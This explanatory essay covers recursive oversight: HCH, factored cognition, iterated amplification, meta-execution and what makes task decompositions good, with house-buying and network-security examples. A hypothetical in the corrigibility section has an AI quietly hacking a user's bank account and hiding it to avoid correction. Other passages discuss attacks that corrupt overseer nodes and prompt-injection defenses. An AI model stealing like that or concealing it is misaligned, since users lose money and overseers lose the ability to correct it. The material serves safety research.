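# Delegation in recursive oversight: how much work a person can hand over and what they must still answer for

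## How a task is divided among many people or models

Recursive oversight is a way of judging work that is too long or difficult for one person to check. The person splits the judgement into parts and gives them to assistants, human or machine, who may split their own parts and pass those on. At each stage, somebody combines the assistants' answers, until the person who asked has an answer to the original question. The idea comes from research on supervising AI systems whose output people cannot assess unaided, but people can also carry out the procedure without machines.

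To train or supervise an AI system, someone must be able to tell good work from bad. In *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018) describe some tasks, such as making economic policy and managing the security of a large computer network, as "beyond human scale", because one person can neither do them nor take in enough to judge how well a machine does them. Waiting for results is possible in principle, but when comparing designs for a public transit system, each new data point takes ten years. Easier measurements can mislead, since a system that learns to maximise user-reported satisfaction may manipulate users into giving high ratings. Recursive oversight tries to solve this problem by dividing the judgement into parts that a person can handle.

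A *node* is a person or model that receives a question and returns an answer. The *delegation tree* is the whole structure of questions, sub-questions and answers, with the person who asked the original question at the top. A node's *decomposition* is the set of sub-questions it creates, together with an *aggregation rule* for turning the answers into an answer to its own question. Its *share of work* is the part of the total task that it does itself.

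### A tree for choosing a house

Suppose a home buyer is considering four cities, each with five neighbourhoods, and cares about six features of a neighbourhood: safety, price, walkability, schools, noise and travel time to work. Working alone, the buyer must make 120 judgements before comparing the neighbourhoods. At an hour each, that would take three weeks of full-time work.

With enough assistants, the buyer can instead ask four of them, one per city, for the best neighbourhood in that city and how good it is. Each city node asks five others about one neighbourhood apiece. Each neighbourhood node asks six more about one feature apiece, and these last nodes look up the facts. One of them, for example, reads the crime figures for a single neighbourhood and writes back a few lines. Counting the buyer, the tree has 1 + 4 + 20 + 120 = 145 nodes. No node reads more than six reports, and the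 buyer reads four.

Every node except the top one sends a report, and the buyer never sees 140 of these 144 reports. If a neighbourhood node misunderstands what it heard about the schools, the buyer finds out only if the city node above it notices.

### Humans consulting HCH

*Humans Consulting HCH* (paulfchristiano, 2018), which the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano first published in January 2016, describes the idealised form of such a tree. In it, a man called Hugh has a machine that answers any question exactly as Hugh would answer it if he had the machine. So Hugh can consult a copy of himself, who can consult another copy, and so on without end. The name HCH stands for "Humans Consulting HCH" and so contains itself.

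Nobody can build HCH, because it needs unlimited copies of one person and, as Rafael Harth noted in a comment on the post, time has to stop for each person while the copies below are working. It is still useful as a target. Christiano offered it as the best way he then had to define "a human's enlightened judgment" precisely, though he granted that it had plenty of problems. He was also unsure about versions that could be built, which replace the perfect imitation with a prediction algorithm or some other real system. He thought a more guarded person would make such a system more likely to reflect that person's interests but less capable.

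HCH is worth approximating only if difficult thinking can be divided across a tree of this kind. This depends on *factored cognition*, the hypothesis that people can solve a hard problem by combining many short, largely separate pieces of thinking, none of which requires anyone to hold the whole problem in mind. HCH may take as many total hours as one person thinking for a very long time, but nobody in the tree thinks for long. Any understanding that one person would build up over months of study has to be passed on through questions and answers instead.

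Estimates of how much such a tree could do are guesses. A commenter, cousin_it, asked Christiano about a tree with ten levels of people, in which each person has a day to think and can put ten questions to the level below. That is about 1.1 billion person-days. Christiano estimated that the tree could do something roughly as hard as getting from no calculus to general relativity, provided people could also pass each other references to large bodies of data. He added that most people were less optimistic. The commenter replied that one day is too short even to become fluent in calculus, and asked what the people in the tree would be doing all day, a question no one in the thread answered.

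### Making the tree end

Another commenter on the same post, Richard Kennaway, asked where the recursion stops. If Hugh responds to a question by putting it to the machine, his copy will do the same, and so will the copy's copy. Vaniver agreed that some strategies fail this way. If Hugh passes on every question unchanged, he creates an endless chain of copies, none of which does any work. Instead, he has to answer whatever he can and split only the questions that are too complicated, perhaps passing down a count of how many times the original question has been split.

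Another problem with endless trees, which Christiano accepted, is that the definition of HCH no longer picks out a single set of answers when a chain of questions can run on forever. cousin_it's example was a "universal answer" that brainwashes whoever reads it into returning the same answer. Every copy's behaviour would be consistent with that of the copies below, so the definition alone could not exclude it. A tree with a bottom avoids this problem because the lowest nodes answer without help. Given how each person responds to what they read, those answers determine the ones a level up, and so on to the top, though the answers may still be bad.

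A more practical reason for a limit is the number of queries. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), which is about debate (a method in which AI systems argue a question before a judge), gives the general formula. If every node asks *q* sub-questions and the splitting goes *d* levels deep, visiting every node at the bottom takes *q* to the power *d* queries. The widths vary in the house tree, so its bottom level has 4 × 5 × 6 = 120 nodes. If each of these feature nodes consulted three sources, with a separate node for each source, the tree would grow from 145 nodes to 505.

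A depth limit caps the number of levels, while a budget caps the number of nodes and lets the participants decide where to use them. *A taxonomy of approaches to capability amplification*, a survey by Ought, a non-profit that studied factored cognition, describes a budget of this kind for workers who have 15 minutes each. A worker who asks a sub-question states how much of her own budget it may use. The answer comes back with the amount actually used, which she deducts from what she has left.

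A budget of 145 calls exactly covers the house tree. The buyer uses one call and allots 36 to each city. Each city node uses one of its 36 and allots seven to each neighbourhood, enough for the neighbourhood node and its six features. If a neighbourhood node's first report shows that prices are too high for the buyer, the node can stop after two calls, and the city node can use the other five elsewhere. A fixed depth limit doesn't allow this, but a budget requires each node to guess in advance which branches will need more calls.

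HCH is the case in which the budget is unlimited. Ought's stated aim was a guarantee for finite budgets, roughly that for any task and any achievable quality of solution, some finite amount of work is enough. It offers no proof of this.

### Iterated amplification

Even a limited tree is expensive to run with people. Iterated amplification, the method that Christiano and colleagues proposed, replaces most of the tree with a trained model. They write H for the human expert, X for the model, and Amplify^H(X) for the team that consists of H and several copies of X. The procedure goes round in a loop:

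1. H receives a question and chooses a sub-question that would help with it.
2. X answers the sub-question. H chooses another, and this repeats a fixed number of times.
3. H reads the answers and writes an answer to the original question.
4. X trains to predict the team's final answers directly from the questions.
5. The team starts again with the improved X in the assistants' places.

At first X answers at random, so H gets no help and can answer only easy questions. X learns to copy those answers. H can then use X's help to answer slightly harder questions, and X learns those next. In the house example, X would first learn to judge a single feature, since a person can do that unaided. A person with six such answers can judge a neighbourhood, and X learns to do that in one step, then learns to judge cities in the same way. By the end, the buyer asks X four questions and gets four answers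 that no longer depend on 140 other reports.

This saves work because only one level of splitting takes place at a time, yet if all goes well the final model approximates an exponentially large team of copies of H. However, Christiano and colleagues note that the trained model may solve a problem in a completely different way from the decomposition used to train it. A buyer who doubts the model's assessment of a city therefore has no chain of smaller reports to check unless someone runs the splitting again.

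OpenAI's *Learning complex goals with iterated amplification* (2018), a short account of the same work, assumes that a person can identify the smaller components of a piece of the task and can do very small instances unaided, such as deciding whether one line of a log file is suspicious. Its example of splitting a task is defending a computer network, which a person could divide into considering attacks on the servers, attacks on the routers, and how the two might interact. The interactions are easy to forget, and a list without them would be incomplete even if it looked tidy.

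The experiments tested little beyond the training loop. Christiano and colleagues used five toy problems, including finding the distance between two points in a network and working out where an item ends up after a fixed shuffle of up to 64 items has been applied many times. For example, the problem of finding where an item lands after five shuffles can be split into finding where it lands after two, finding where an item in that position lands after two more, and looking up the result of one more shuffle. A hand-written program did the splitting in place of a person, and a second model learned to imitate the program so that the researchers could use it less often.

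X learned all five problems almost as fast as a model trained on the correct answers, using about twice as much computation per question. It needed 6,000 to 24,000 calls to the splitting program, while ordinary training on correct answers took tens of millions of examples. So the loop can be stable and need few examples when tasks are split correctly. In these problems the splitting was correct by construction, and the paper acknowledges that the results do not show whether people can split interesting real tasks. Christiano's wider programme also included two methods that combine agents into a group: *reliability amplification*, which makes the group fail less often, and *security amplification*, which makes it harder to mislead with a harmful input.

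### What a node still answers for

A lot can depend on a node in one of these trees even if it does very little work. A node's *responsibility* here means whatever it has to get right for the answer it sends up to be right, and doesn't imply blame or legal liability. A node that delegates nearly everything is still responsible for choosing how to divide the task, combining the answers, and stating how reliable the result is.

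Completing subtasks well cannot make up for choosing the wrong ones. *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* (2026), which trains language models to delegate to copies of themselves, treats choosing subtasks as a separate capability because rewarding a model when its subtasks succeed does not measure whether they were the right ones to create.

Combining the answers takes judgment, because this is where the asker's values enter. In the transit example of Christiano and colleagues, assistants can estimate costs, delays and crowding, but someone has to decide how to weigh them and which risks are acceptable. There is no external standard for a good answer, and the goal is present only in how the person combines the sub-answers. The house buyer who lets a city node weigh school quality against price has handed over part of the decision about what they want.

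For reliability, *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* requires a combining rule to return the correct answer when the sub-answers are correct. This doesn't cover cases where a sub-answer may be wrong. A price node that found only two recent sales needs to say so, because otherwise the neighbourhood node will give a guess the same weight as a well-supported figure.

A worker can divide a task wrongly by keeping too much of it or by splitting it badly. A city node with 15 minutes that reads all thirty feature reports from its city, instead of five neighbourhood reports, keeps too much and has only thirty seconds for each. A buyer who asks the four city nodes "is this a good city to live in?" splits the task badly. The best neighbourhood may be in a mediocre city, and the buyer will then miss it even though every node answered correctly. Ought says that a worker can reduce her responsibility by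 doing only a tiny piece of the task, but must then get that reduction right. If she takes on too much or splits badly, and does not make clear how far others can rely on her result, the flaw can affect the whole computation. An error at the top spoils the answer, while an error in the middle spoils it if the nodes that use the result are not careful enough.

### Coordinators and sub-agents today

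Software in which one language model coordinates others now looks much like these trees. In Claude Code, a programming tool, a sub-agent works in its own context (the text a model has in view) and returns only a summary, according to Anthropic's *Create custom subagents*. OpenClaw, an agent program, removes the tools for delegating from agents at a maximum depth, and by default limits each agent to five active children. *Hermes* (2026), a method for training models to delegate, separates agents nearly as strictly as HCH does. A sub-agent sees its assigned task but never the original problem, and the delegating agent sees only the reports.

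Today's coding agents usually divide a task for a different purpose. The programmer Simon Willison says the main value of sub-agents is that they save space in the coordinating model's context, and that this model can review its own output if it has room. In the proposals of 2016 to 2018, people split a task because the person who asked could not judge the whole. The success of coding agents is therefore weak evidence for recursive oversight. It is weaker still because, as *Self-Evaluating Recursive Agents* points out, someone can typically check the agents' final result, for instance by running the code, whereas oversight is hard when nobody can check the result.

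Some of the drawbacks carry over. *The Orchestrator's Tax*, by a practitioner who asked a coordinating agent to criticise its own use of four sub-agents, notes that each extra sub-agent repeats some work and adds another stream of information to reconcile. Vaniver had foreseen this repetition in HCH, where separate branches might prove the same lemma thousands of times. The duty to say how reliable the answer is gets the least room. In *Hermes*, the instructions for the delegating agent's last step allow it at most two concise lines besides the final answer.

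## How small each node's share can be

The house tree doesn't specify how much of the task each node should look at. A city node could read five short reports or a hundred pages about the city. Published proposals also range from nodes that spend a whole day on their part to nodes that read about ten words.

William Saunders, who wrote commentaries on Christiano's approach, named the two extremes. A *high-bandwidth overseer* is a person who gets between 15 minutes and a day for a task, reads as much of the material as time allows, and can look at the results of anything they delegate. A *low-bandwidth overseer* may respond only to inputs from a fixed, finite list. This limit applies to both the original question and the answers to delegated questions, so the person has to pass on anything longer without reading it.

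Christiano guessed that a list of 10⁸ possible inputs would probably be safe and that one of 10³⁰ would probably not be. Saunders converted these figures to between 10 and 38 words of typical English, or between 6 and 24 pixels of a coarse grey image. A neighbourhood node at the lower limit could read "two burglaries last year, prices rising, good primary school" and little more.

A low-bandwidth person can receive so few possible inputs that a research team could in principle write down the person's response to each one and replace the person with a table. Saunders argued that anyone who doubts that a vast number of such tables could do a task should also doubt that low-bandwidth people could do it. He worried that readers were overconfident about the proposal because they pictured sensible people reading whole documents, but also drew confidence from Christiano's optimism, which was mostly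 about nodes that read almost nothing.

### Meta-execution

Christiano's method for working with such small inputs is *meta-execution*. Every question is a message, a short text that may contain pointers to other messages or to agents. A node can pass a pointer on without opening it, or open it to see another short text, which may contain more pointers. The node can also start a new agent, send an agent a message and see the reply, or finish by replying to whoever asked. Each pointer it opens and each message it sends uses one unit of a budget.

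Suppose a node has to find the cheapest house in a long list. The message describes the list as a first house, [green], followed by the rest of the list, [purple]. The node asks another agent for the cheapest house in [purple] and gets back a pointer, [black]. It then asks a third agent which of [green] and [black] is cheaper, and returns that pointer as its answer without having read any prices. The agent that compares the two prices can work digit by digit in the same way. The system also gets the final answer in pieces, by asking for the first character and then the remainder, and it can reduce these to yes-or-no questions.

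A tree can answer a question that no node has seen in full. Nobody can edit a message after sending it, so a node only has to consider which reply would be accurate and helpful, not who else might be relying on an old version.

*Recursive Language Models* (2025) describes a present-day relative of this scheme, designed to handle long prompts. The user's prompt stays outside the model, as a variable in a programming environment, and the model writes code to inspect parts of it or send them to further model calls. If the model can hold *K* tokens (word fragments) and each turn adds *c* of them, the coordinating model gets at most *K*/*c* turns, but it can start any number of sub-calls in each. If *K* is 200,000 and *c* is 2,000, the limit is 100 turns. A sub-call can still read as much as fits in its window, so the design is high-bandwidth even though it uses pointers.

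### Why small shares may be safer

Christiano went this far for security. In his usage, an agent is *corrigible* if it honestly helps the people in charge and leaves them able to notice and correct mistakes. An *attack* is a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop cooperating, such as a clever argument that persuades a person to sabotage the work. Voting among copies helps when one copy fails by chance, but ten copies that read the same persuasive argument will all fail together. Saunders added that a corrupted node can pass the attack on to others, and that a larger tree has more places where an attack can start.

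Security amplification tries to keep any one person from seeing a whole attack. Suppose we can measure how complex a question is, and let k⁰ be the complexity of the "foundational" questions, which are too simple to split further, and kᴬ the complexity of the simplest attack that works on one person. If kᴬ is larger than k⁰, a group can split every question into pieces less complex than kᴬ, so no member ever reads anything complex enough to be an attack. An attack on the group would then have to be more complex than an attack on one of its members. Christiano hoped to repeat the step, building groups out of groups, until no attack of a feasible size remained.

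His measure starts from a thought experiment in which somebody asks him to pick a question at random, by any method that isn't actively malicious. He might type random characters or think of something that happened to him. Half the time, he stipulates, he invents a question and then picks one of the sub-questions that come up in answering it. If µ(Q) is the probability that all this produces the question Q, the complexity of Q is

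k(Q) = −log µ(Q).

With logarithms to base 2, a question that comes up once in 1,024 draws has a complexity of 10 bits, and one that comes up once in a million draws has about 20. A person is very unlikely to produce a carefully built attack by chance, so its complexity is high.

Splitting a question can lower the complexity because the same sub-question often serves many purposes. "When did [a] happen?" comes up for someone who asks whether [a] was a cause of the Great Depression, and also for someone who asks whether [a] was a consequence of the Spanish flu. Each of these parent questions is another route by which a random draw can arrive at the sub-question. If the possible parents of a sub-question Q′ are Q₁, Q₂ and so on, and each parent has N sub-questions, then

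µ(Q′) ≥ [µ(Q₁) + µ(Q₂) + …] / 2N.

A sub-question Q′ is simpler than its actual parent if its probability, µ(Q′), is larger than the parent's. The formula guarantees this whenever the actual parent makes up less than 1/(2N) of the parents' combined probability, which means that someone who sees only Q′ must have little chance of guessing which parent it came from. The fraction includes a 2 because Christiano draws a sub-question only half the time, and an N because he then picks one of N.

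In Christiano's example, N = 16, so 2N is 32, or 2⁵, and each sub-question has to discard about 5 bits of information about its parent. If 32 equally likely parents could have produced the sub-question, the formula only guarantees that it is no more complex than they are. With 64 possible parents, it is at least one bit simpler, and with 1,024 it is at least five bits simpler. The requirement grows slowly with the number of sub-questions, reaching only about 11 bits at 1,000.

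The house tree has sub-questions of both kinds. "What were the crime figures here last year?" could come from any of thousands of buyers, reporters or town planners, so it discards much of the information in its parent question. "Is this street safe for a nurse with a bad knee who walks home at three in the morning?" reveals almost all of that information, but it is also the question the buyer most wants answered.

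### How many questions are safe

The remaining step is to show that the foundational questions are harmless. Christiano suggested testing them by brute force on a thoughtful AI researcher briefed on every known problem. He estimated that a person who makes up a question every 30 seconds, 40 hours a week, would produce about 200,000 in a year, and ten people would produce two million. He suspected that a little deliberate searching would find attacks at least ten to a thousand times as often as drawing questions at random. At a hundred times, the ten people would cover the equivalent of 200 million random questions in a year.

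He therefore felt fairly safe assuming that 10⁸ random questions (about 27 bits) would contain no attack. He felt unsafe assuming the same of 10³⁰ (about 100 bits), and didn't know where in between the assumption would become unsafe. These are intuitions about a search he proposed but did not report carrying out.

Christiano was also sure that his definition of complexity was wrong and expected that someone could find a better one. He thought the right one would involve a structure in which any small set of sub-questions leads back to a much larger set of parent questions. He also said he still had to argue that every question above the foundational level breaks into strictly simpler pieces. The safety argument depends heavily on that claim because a real attacker does not choose messages at random. If some harmful messages split only into pieces that are nearly as unusual as the whole, the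 argument does not cover them. It also barely covers harmless steps that combine into a harmful whole.

Software designers now use narrow channels to defend against *prompt injection*, in which a web page, email or other text contains instructions that hijack the model reading it. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* (2025) describes pairing a privileged model, which can use tools but never reads untrusted text, with a quarantined model, which reads that text but has no tools. The privileged model can pass the quarantined model's results around by reference without reading them, much as a node in meta-execution does. *Preventing Prompt Injection with Type-Directed Privilege Separation* (2025) lets the quarantined model report back, but only in restricted data types, such as whole numbers, that cannot contain a command.

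In both designs, one model still reads the whole untrusted text, and only its report is limited. This protects the choice of actions better than it protects their content. *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections* describes a related pattern in which a malicious calendar entry cannot change which steps the program takes but can still change what an email says. Meta-execution would go further and split up the calendar entry itself.

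### What a translator cannot pass on

Some skills can't be used when each person's share of the work is very small. Wei Dai, one of the proposal's most persistent critics, gave the example of translation. A good translator has learned from a huge number of sentences, but can draw on that experience only by reading a sentence and seeing what comes to mind. If each translator in the tree sees only two or three words, nobody reads the whole sentence, and most of that experience goes unused.

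Christiano accepted this but proposed to keep breaking tasks down and let the quality of translation fall. He wrote that after enough rounds, the nodes might not know French at all and could only recommend a French–English dictionary. He described the result as an impoverished overseer who can respond only to the billion or so most common questions.

The tree could still try to rebuild translation from explicit steps. When Wei Dai gave a twenty-word sentence about undisciplined children who could not sit still, Christiano sketched how meta-execution would find its meaning. A node tries all nineteen ways of cutting the sentence in two. For each cut, it asks for the likely meanings of both halves, then how plausible each combination of meanings is. Nodes further down ask whether a phrase is an idiom or search a large database for similar constructions.

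Wei Dai had chosen the sentence because it was subtly ambiguous. Christiano's sketch produced the obvious reading. Christiano said the tree would have to go a lot deeper to find the other reading, perhaps through a very large database search. He also noted the full tree was exponentially slow.

The explicit route has another drawback. Wei Dai pointed out that machine learning systems could already learn to translate from examples, but he knew of none that could learn linguistics and then use it to translate. A tree that has to rely on linguistics may fall behind a system that learns translation directly. Christiano agreed that this restriction applies to iterated amplification in general. Wei Dai also asked how such a tree would learn from complaints about bad translations, since an ordinary network adjusts automatically, while someone would have to trace the fault through an enormous tree.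 Saunders suggested working backwards from the wrong word, asking at each node which input would have to change, and thought designers might have to build trees with this in mind.

Christiano was more hopeful about vision. He had played three rounds of a game in which two people argue about what a picture shows. One player says it is a cat because the ears are pointed, then supports this with a claim about the lines that form the ear, and so on down to a single pixel. The judge may look at that pixel. Christiano believed the honest player could win quite easily, and took this as a strong sign that a tree could classify images from the pixels up. But three informal rounds are weak evidence, and the game follows only one line of argument, while a classifier would have to build the whole tree.

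### Understanding the request and staying corrigible

Translation is a convenient example because anyone can see the quality drop. Wei Dai worried more that the same loss affects understanding what a person means and being corrigible towards them, the two things a safe assistant most needs.

People with a shallow knowledge of a language often don't notice that a sentence is ambiguous. Similarly, a tree of nodes that each see a fragment would tend to take requests too literally, without detecting that it had misread them. Corrigibility raises the same difficulty. Wei Dai found that when he tries to be helpful, he builds up a picture of the other person, uses it to interpret the request, and weighs the person's wishes against their values and their need to stay in control. Much of this relies on judgement he could not write down as steps. In his example of a failure, a user asks for money and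 the system quietly hacks into the user's bank account, without detecting that the user would think this wrong.

Christiano considered that a mistake about what the user wants, not a failure of corrigibility, and thought a competent system would easily avoid it. The system would be incorrigible if it hid the theft because it knew the user would otherwise correct it. He hoped to start from nodes that never pursue goals in that way and to let competence, including the ability to notice ambiguity, grow with the tree. He agreed that a small core of reasoning could not reliably detect ambiguities by itself. Wei Dai later wrote that he had seriously misunderstood what Christiano meant by corrigibility. The narrower objection that a corrigible tree may misunderstand people too often to be useful is still serious.

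The nodes could also consult books, recordings and human experts for information they lack. Christiano conceded that outside information brings back the danger of attacks, but thought this approach would at least separate that danger from the problem of training the system. Wei Dai replied that if the small nodes do little more than carry out literal instructions, it is unclear why anyone should use them when ordinary machine learning could use the same sources. Dai also argued that an outside expert is in the same position as the original overseer, because long exchanges could corrupt the expert and short ones leave out most of what the expert knows.

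Saunders suggested that a safety team could spend years writing a manual on how to split questions corrigibly, test it on many people, and then hire workers to study it closely and follow it. A worker who sees only ten words would not need to rediscover good judgement, because the team would have put it into the rules. The manual could also set definitions, which would help with another commenter's concern that small differences in how people understand a word build up as messages pass along a chain.

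Wei Dai objected that relying on a manual gives up one of the proposal's main attractions, which was that the system would learn to reason as humans do, so researchers would not have to foresee every problem. A manual puts that burden back on the researchers. Saunders partly agreed. He argued that a person with a manual is still more robust than a lookup table, because they can see past a typo and answer the intended question, but he admitted that a low-bandwidth worker can notice and fix only a limited range of problems.

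### Can people with one day master a hard subject?

High-bandwidth nodes avoid much of this trouble, but even a day may be too short. *Challenges to Christiano's capability amplification proposal* (Yudkowsky, 2018) asks how a system of bright people who know arithmetic but little other mathematics could invent Hessian-free optimisation, a way of training neural networks that uses information about curvature. Each person works for at most one day, which is long enough to learn algebra. Yudkowsky chose this example because no everyday comparison explains the method well enough for someone without calculus to use it in a design. The limit is one day because training needs a great many examples of people at work, and nobody could collect enough if each person took a month.

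In the comments on his post about HCH, Christiano made a far more hopeful guess, that ten levels of people working one day each could get as far as general relativity. That tree contains about three million years of thought, but any line from top to bottom passes through only ten people, and cousin_it objected that none of them has time to become fluent in calculus. Christiano's guess assumed pointers, which let a node pass on a textbook written by another branch, but someone would still have to spend their one day reading it.

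Vaniver gives the most concrete picture of such a day in that thread. A person who cannot prove a conjecture names three lemmas that would make it provable and passes them down. The next person does the same for the first lemma, and so on until someone receives a statement they can prove directly. This works well if the person at the top can think of useful lemmas. In a subject that doesn't exist yet, that may take more understanding than anyone can acquire in a day. If the models already know calculus, cousin_it's example no longer applies, but the tree must still produce ideas that none of its nodes started with.

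In one sense, nodes with small shares can do hard things. Yang, Srebro and Li (2026), in *Recursive Models for Long-Horizon Reasoning*, proved that a model which calls itself on sub-problems can carry out any computation while each call holds only the original input and a little more. The extra amount grows with the logarithm of the number of steps, so numbering a billion steps takes only about 30 binary digits. In the proof, the calls imitate a Turing machine, a simple abstract computer, and each call needs only a time step and a position on the machine's tape. Ought had made a similar observation, that recursion and pointers together are enough to run any program.

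Yudkowsky had already ruled out this kind of answer by asking how the nodes could succeed without simply operating a machine that does the thinking for them. He compared such a tree to John Searle's Chinese room, in which a man who knows no Chinese follows rules that produce fluent Chinese replies. The man's taste in food does not affect what the room orders at a restaurant. Similarly, honest people who each perform one meaningless step cannot tell whether the whole is doing good or harm, so their honesty does not make the whole honest.

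Christiano agreed that a group of well-meaning agents can pursue a bad goal, but he argued that bad goals come from particular kinds of optimisation and that nodes might combine their work without introducing those kinds. He thought people with short working lives would eventually reach good enough answers, but Yudkowsky doubted that a system of one-day workers with an IQ of 90 would ever invent the wheel. Both saw how well people can split up intellectual work as a central uncertainty, and Christiano wanted to settle it by experiment.

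He also asked whether low-bandwidth nodes have a property he called universality, meaning that enough copies of the impoverished overseer could become as capable as anyone liked without getting stuck. If people are universal at all, then everything a person could put into words in a lifetime is a sufficient set of questions. It is much less clear whether a set small enough to test would be sufficient. He gave about even odds that amplification, if it works, would rest on an explicit core of reasoning that people understand rather than a messy one learned from human behaviour.

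### Too much and too little

Even without an attack, a node that sees too much can learn to rely on information irrelevant to its question. In *Recursive Language Models Generalize Out of Domain*, Yang, Li and colleagues (2026) trained small models to evaluate nested arithmetic expressions. Some models read the full record of the calculation at every step. Others read only the current sub-problem and passed back only its answer. Both groups were nearly perfect on records as long as those in training. On records 1.25 to 1.5 times the training limit, the models that read only the sub-problem got 99.3% right, while those that read the full record got 24.5%.

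A model that sees everything can learn shortcuts, such as copying a number that happens to match the answer in the training examples. Showing it only the sub-problem prevents this. The model then also sees the same sub-problem under many different parents, which is what makes a sub-question simple by Christiano's measure. Accuracy with the narrow view still fell to 76.4% on records more than five times the training limit, because some of the sub-problems were longer than any in training.

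Giving a node too little information creates work elsewhere. Yang, Srebro and Li's construction may need an exponentially deep chain of calls, and the calls may repeat one another's work unless something stores the results. Splitting a task also can't shrink the text that a call has to read. If the answer is somewhere in a long document, a small share is useful only once some node has been given the right passage. When the same researchers trained a model on logic puzzles, they gave every call the whole original puzzle and let each parent keep a copy of what it had asked. The model reached 98% accuracy on easy puzzles and 64% on hard ones, where guessing gets 50%. It had not been trained on puzzles at the hard level.

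Saunders concluded that it is practical to begin with pieces that take 15 minutes or a day. If people cannot split a task into pieces of that size, they won't manage it with ten-word pieces either. If they can, it may be possible to divide each piece again.

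## What makes a decomposition good or bad

Small pieces are not necessarily useful ones. The home buyer who asked whether each city was a good place to live got four correct answers to four small questions and could still miss the best neighbourhood. A good decomposition has to pass four tests:

1. If every sub-answer is correct, combining them gives the correct answer to the original question.
2. Each sub-question is easier than the original.
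3. Whoever receives a sub-question can answer it from what comes with it, without knowing the rest of the task.
4. The node can find the split with the time and knowledge it has.

It is hard to pass all four at once. Very small questions are easy to answer but may leave out how the parts affect one another. A question about those effects may need most of the original context. *LAGO* (2026), which trains a coordinating model to divide tasks, reports that dividing them more finely is not always better.

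### Correct parts and a correct whole

*How to Have a Sensitive Debate* gives a formal version of the requirement that correct sub-answers produce a correct answer. It covers yes-or-no questions. Let x be the original question and L(x) its correct answer, written 1 for yes and 0 for no. A node splits x into sub-questions y = (y₁, …, y_q) and gets back answers z = (z₁, …, z_q). A *one-step aggregator*, M, takes x, y and z and either rejects the split, whatever the answers are, or accepts it and returns 1 or 0. If it accepts, then

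M(x, y, z) = L(x) whenever zᵢ = L(yᵢ) for every i.

In words, if the aggregator accepts a split and every sub-answer is right, the combined answer is right too.

The simplest aggregator is AND, which returns yes only if every sub-answer is yes. It suits a claim that is true if all its supporting claims are true. Another aggregator is majority vote. The paper's example is a social science claim that a reader would accept if most published papers in the field supported it.

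An aggregator may reject a correct split if people can't easily verify that it is correct. According to the paper, this is acceptable because the aggregator's rule is still useful if it accepts most of the obviously valid splits. As a result, a question stays unanswered if all its good splits are hard to verify.

Splits that satisfy the definition can differ greatly in how sensitive they are to wrong sub-answers. A split can also satisfy it while achieving nothing, for example by passing x down unchanged and returning whatever comes back. The definition therefore needs a separate requirement that the parts be easier than the whole.

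Rafael Harth, whose series of posts *Factored Cognition* tries to make these ideas precise, treats the combining step as one more claim. If three statements support a conclusion, he adds a fourth, that the first three together imply it. Anyone who rejects the conclusion must then reject at least one of the four, and can also ask for a further explanation of the combining step. These explanations have to stop somewhere, so a person must eventually judge, without further help, whether some set of parts supports the whole.

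### Defending a network

In OpenAI's example of defending a computer network, it is easy to forget the sub-question of how attacks on the servers and the routers might interact. It is also easy to construct a case where omitting it gives a wrong answer.

Suppose the network has one server and one router. The server holds customer records and obeys administrator commands from any machine inside the building without asking for a password. The router has a fault that lets outsiders send messages through it as if they came from inside. One node checks the server, assuming that the router works, and correctly reports under that assumption that no outsider can give the server commands. Another node checks the router, assuming that the server protects its own records, and correctly reports under that assumption that the fault exposes nothing, because the router stores no records.

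If the aggregation rule is AND, meaning the network is safe when both parts are safe, the sub-answers are (1, 1) and the rule returns 1. The correct answer is 0, because an outsider can send an administrator command through the router and read the records. Both nodes answered their questions correctly, so the error is entirely the fault of whoever wrote the questions. If they add a third sub-question, whether the parts are safe from an attack that uses a weakness in both, its correct answer is 0. The sub-answers are then (1, 1, 0), and AND returns 0.

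The node that gets the third question can't answer it without being told that the server trusts machines inside the building and that the router lets outsiders pose as insiders. If the node that checks the router reports only "safe", it leaves out the fault, because the fault looks harmless when the router is considered alone.

The number of possible interactions also grows quickly. Ten devices form 45 pairs, and a hundred form 4,950 pairs and 161,700 groups of three. A node that asks about every pair has a lot of work to do and will still miss an attack that needs three devices. It can limit its questions to devices that exchange messages, but then it has to know which ones do, and a mistake about that can again make the final answer wrong.

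### What each part has to report

Software that divides a long document among several language models has the same difficulty. *When Does Divide and Conquer Work for Long Context LLM?* (Xu, Zhu and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of finding the second smallest number in a long list. The obvious instruction, asking each model for the second smallest number in its own part, can lose the answer. If one part contains 1, 8 and 12 and the other contains 2, 9 and 15, the models correctly return 8 and 9. The right answer is 2, which no aggregation rule can recover from 8 and 9. If each model returns its two smallest numbers instead, the coordinator receives 1, 8, 2 and 9 and can pick out 2.

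Xu and colleagues separate the losses in such a system into three factors:

ρ_system = ρ_task × ρ_agg × ρ_model.

Each ρ is the fraction of the score kept at one stage. ρ_task compares what the best available combining rule could achieve, given the best possible part-answers, with a perfect answer. ρ_agg compares the actual combining rule with the best one, and ρ_model accounts for workers' mistakes. If the three values are 0.6, 0.95 and 0.9, the system gets about 51% of the ideal score. Perfect workers would raise this to 57%, and a perfect combining rule as well would raise it to 60%. Only a different split, or fuller reports from the parts, can raise it further. The paper calls this the "silo effect". It's hard to tell how much of a loss comes from the split, because nobody can directly observe the best possible part-answers or the best combining rule.

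Ought's *Factored Cognition* describes the parts of a decomposed task as "mostly independent" and leaves open which tasks, if any, can't be split this way. Engineering design may often be one of them. In a comment on a post about splitting problems, one engineer wrote that teams of ten work because the members constantly explain things to each other and end up with largely overlapping knowledge. On his projects, the best way to fix a problem with a laser was sometimes to change the algorithm. He thought replacing the ten people with a hundred who each spent a tenth of the time would make the project collapse.

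One version of HCH could help with this by letting a node talk to the same assistant repeatedly and give one assistant a pointer to another. In the network example, the node studying the interaction could then question the other two. Harth thought this version dealt with missing context, but not with his other objections.

### Easier parts

Harth's first idea was that a good sub-question has a short solution, where the solution means whatever the rest of the work needs to know. A chess player who spends an hour on a position learns many things that are hard to summarise, but one who spends the hour on a single bishop move may only need to remember that the move is terrible. Similarly, three teams can each write a third of a 900,000-line program almost separately if each needs only a brief description of how the other parts behave.

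A commenter objected that some good splits have long solutions. If a task is to compute two long strings and then combine them by a simple rule, it makes sense to compute each string separately, however long it is. The commenter preferred to measure the total effort of solving the problem with a given split. Harth called this a really good comment and wasn't sure how to answer it. Very hard questions can also have short solutions, such as "Is this network safe?", which has a one-word answer.

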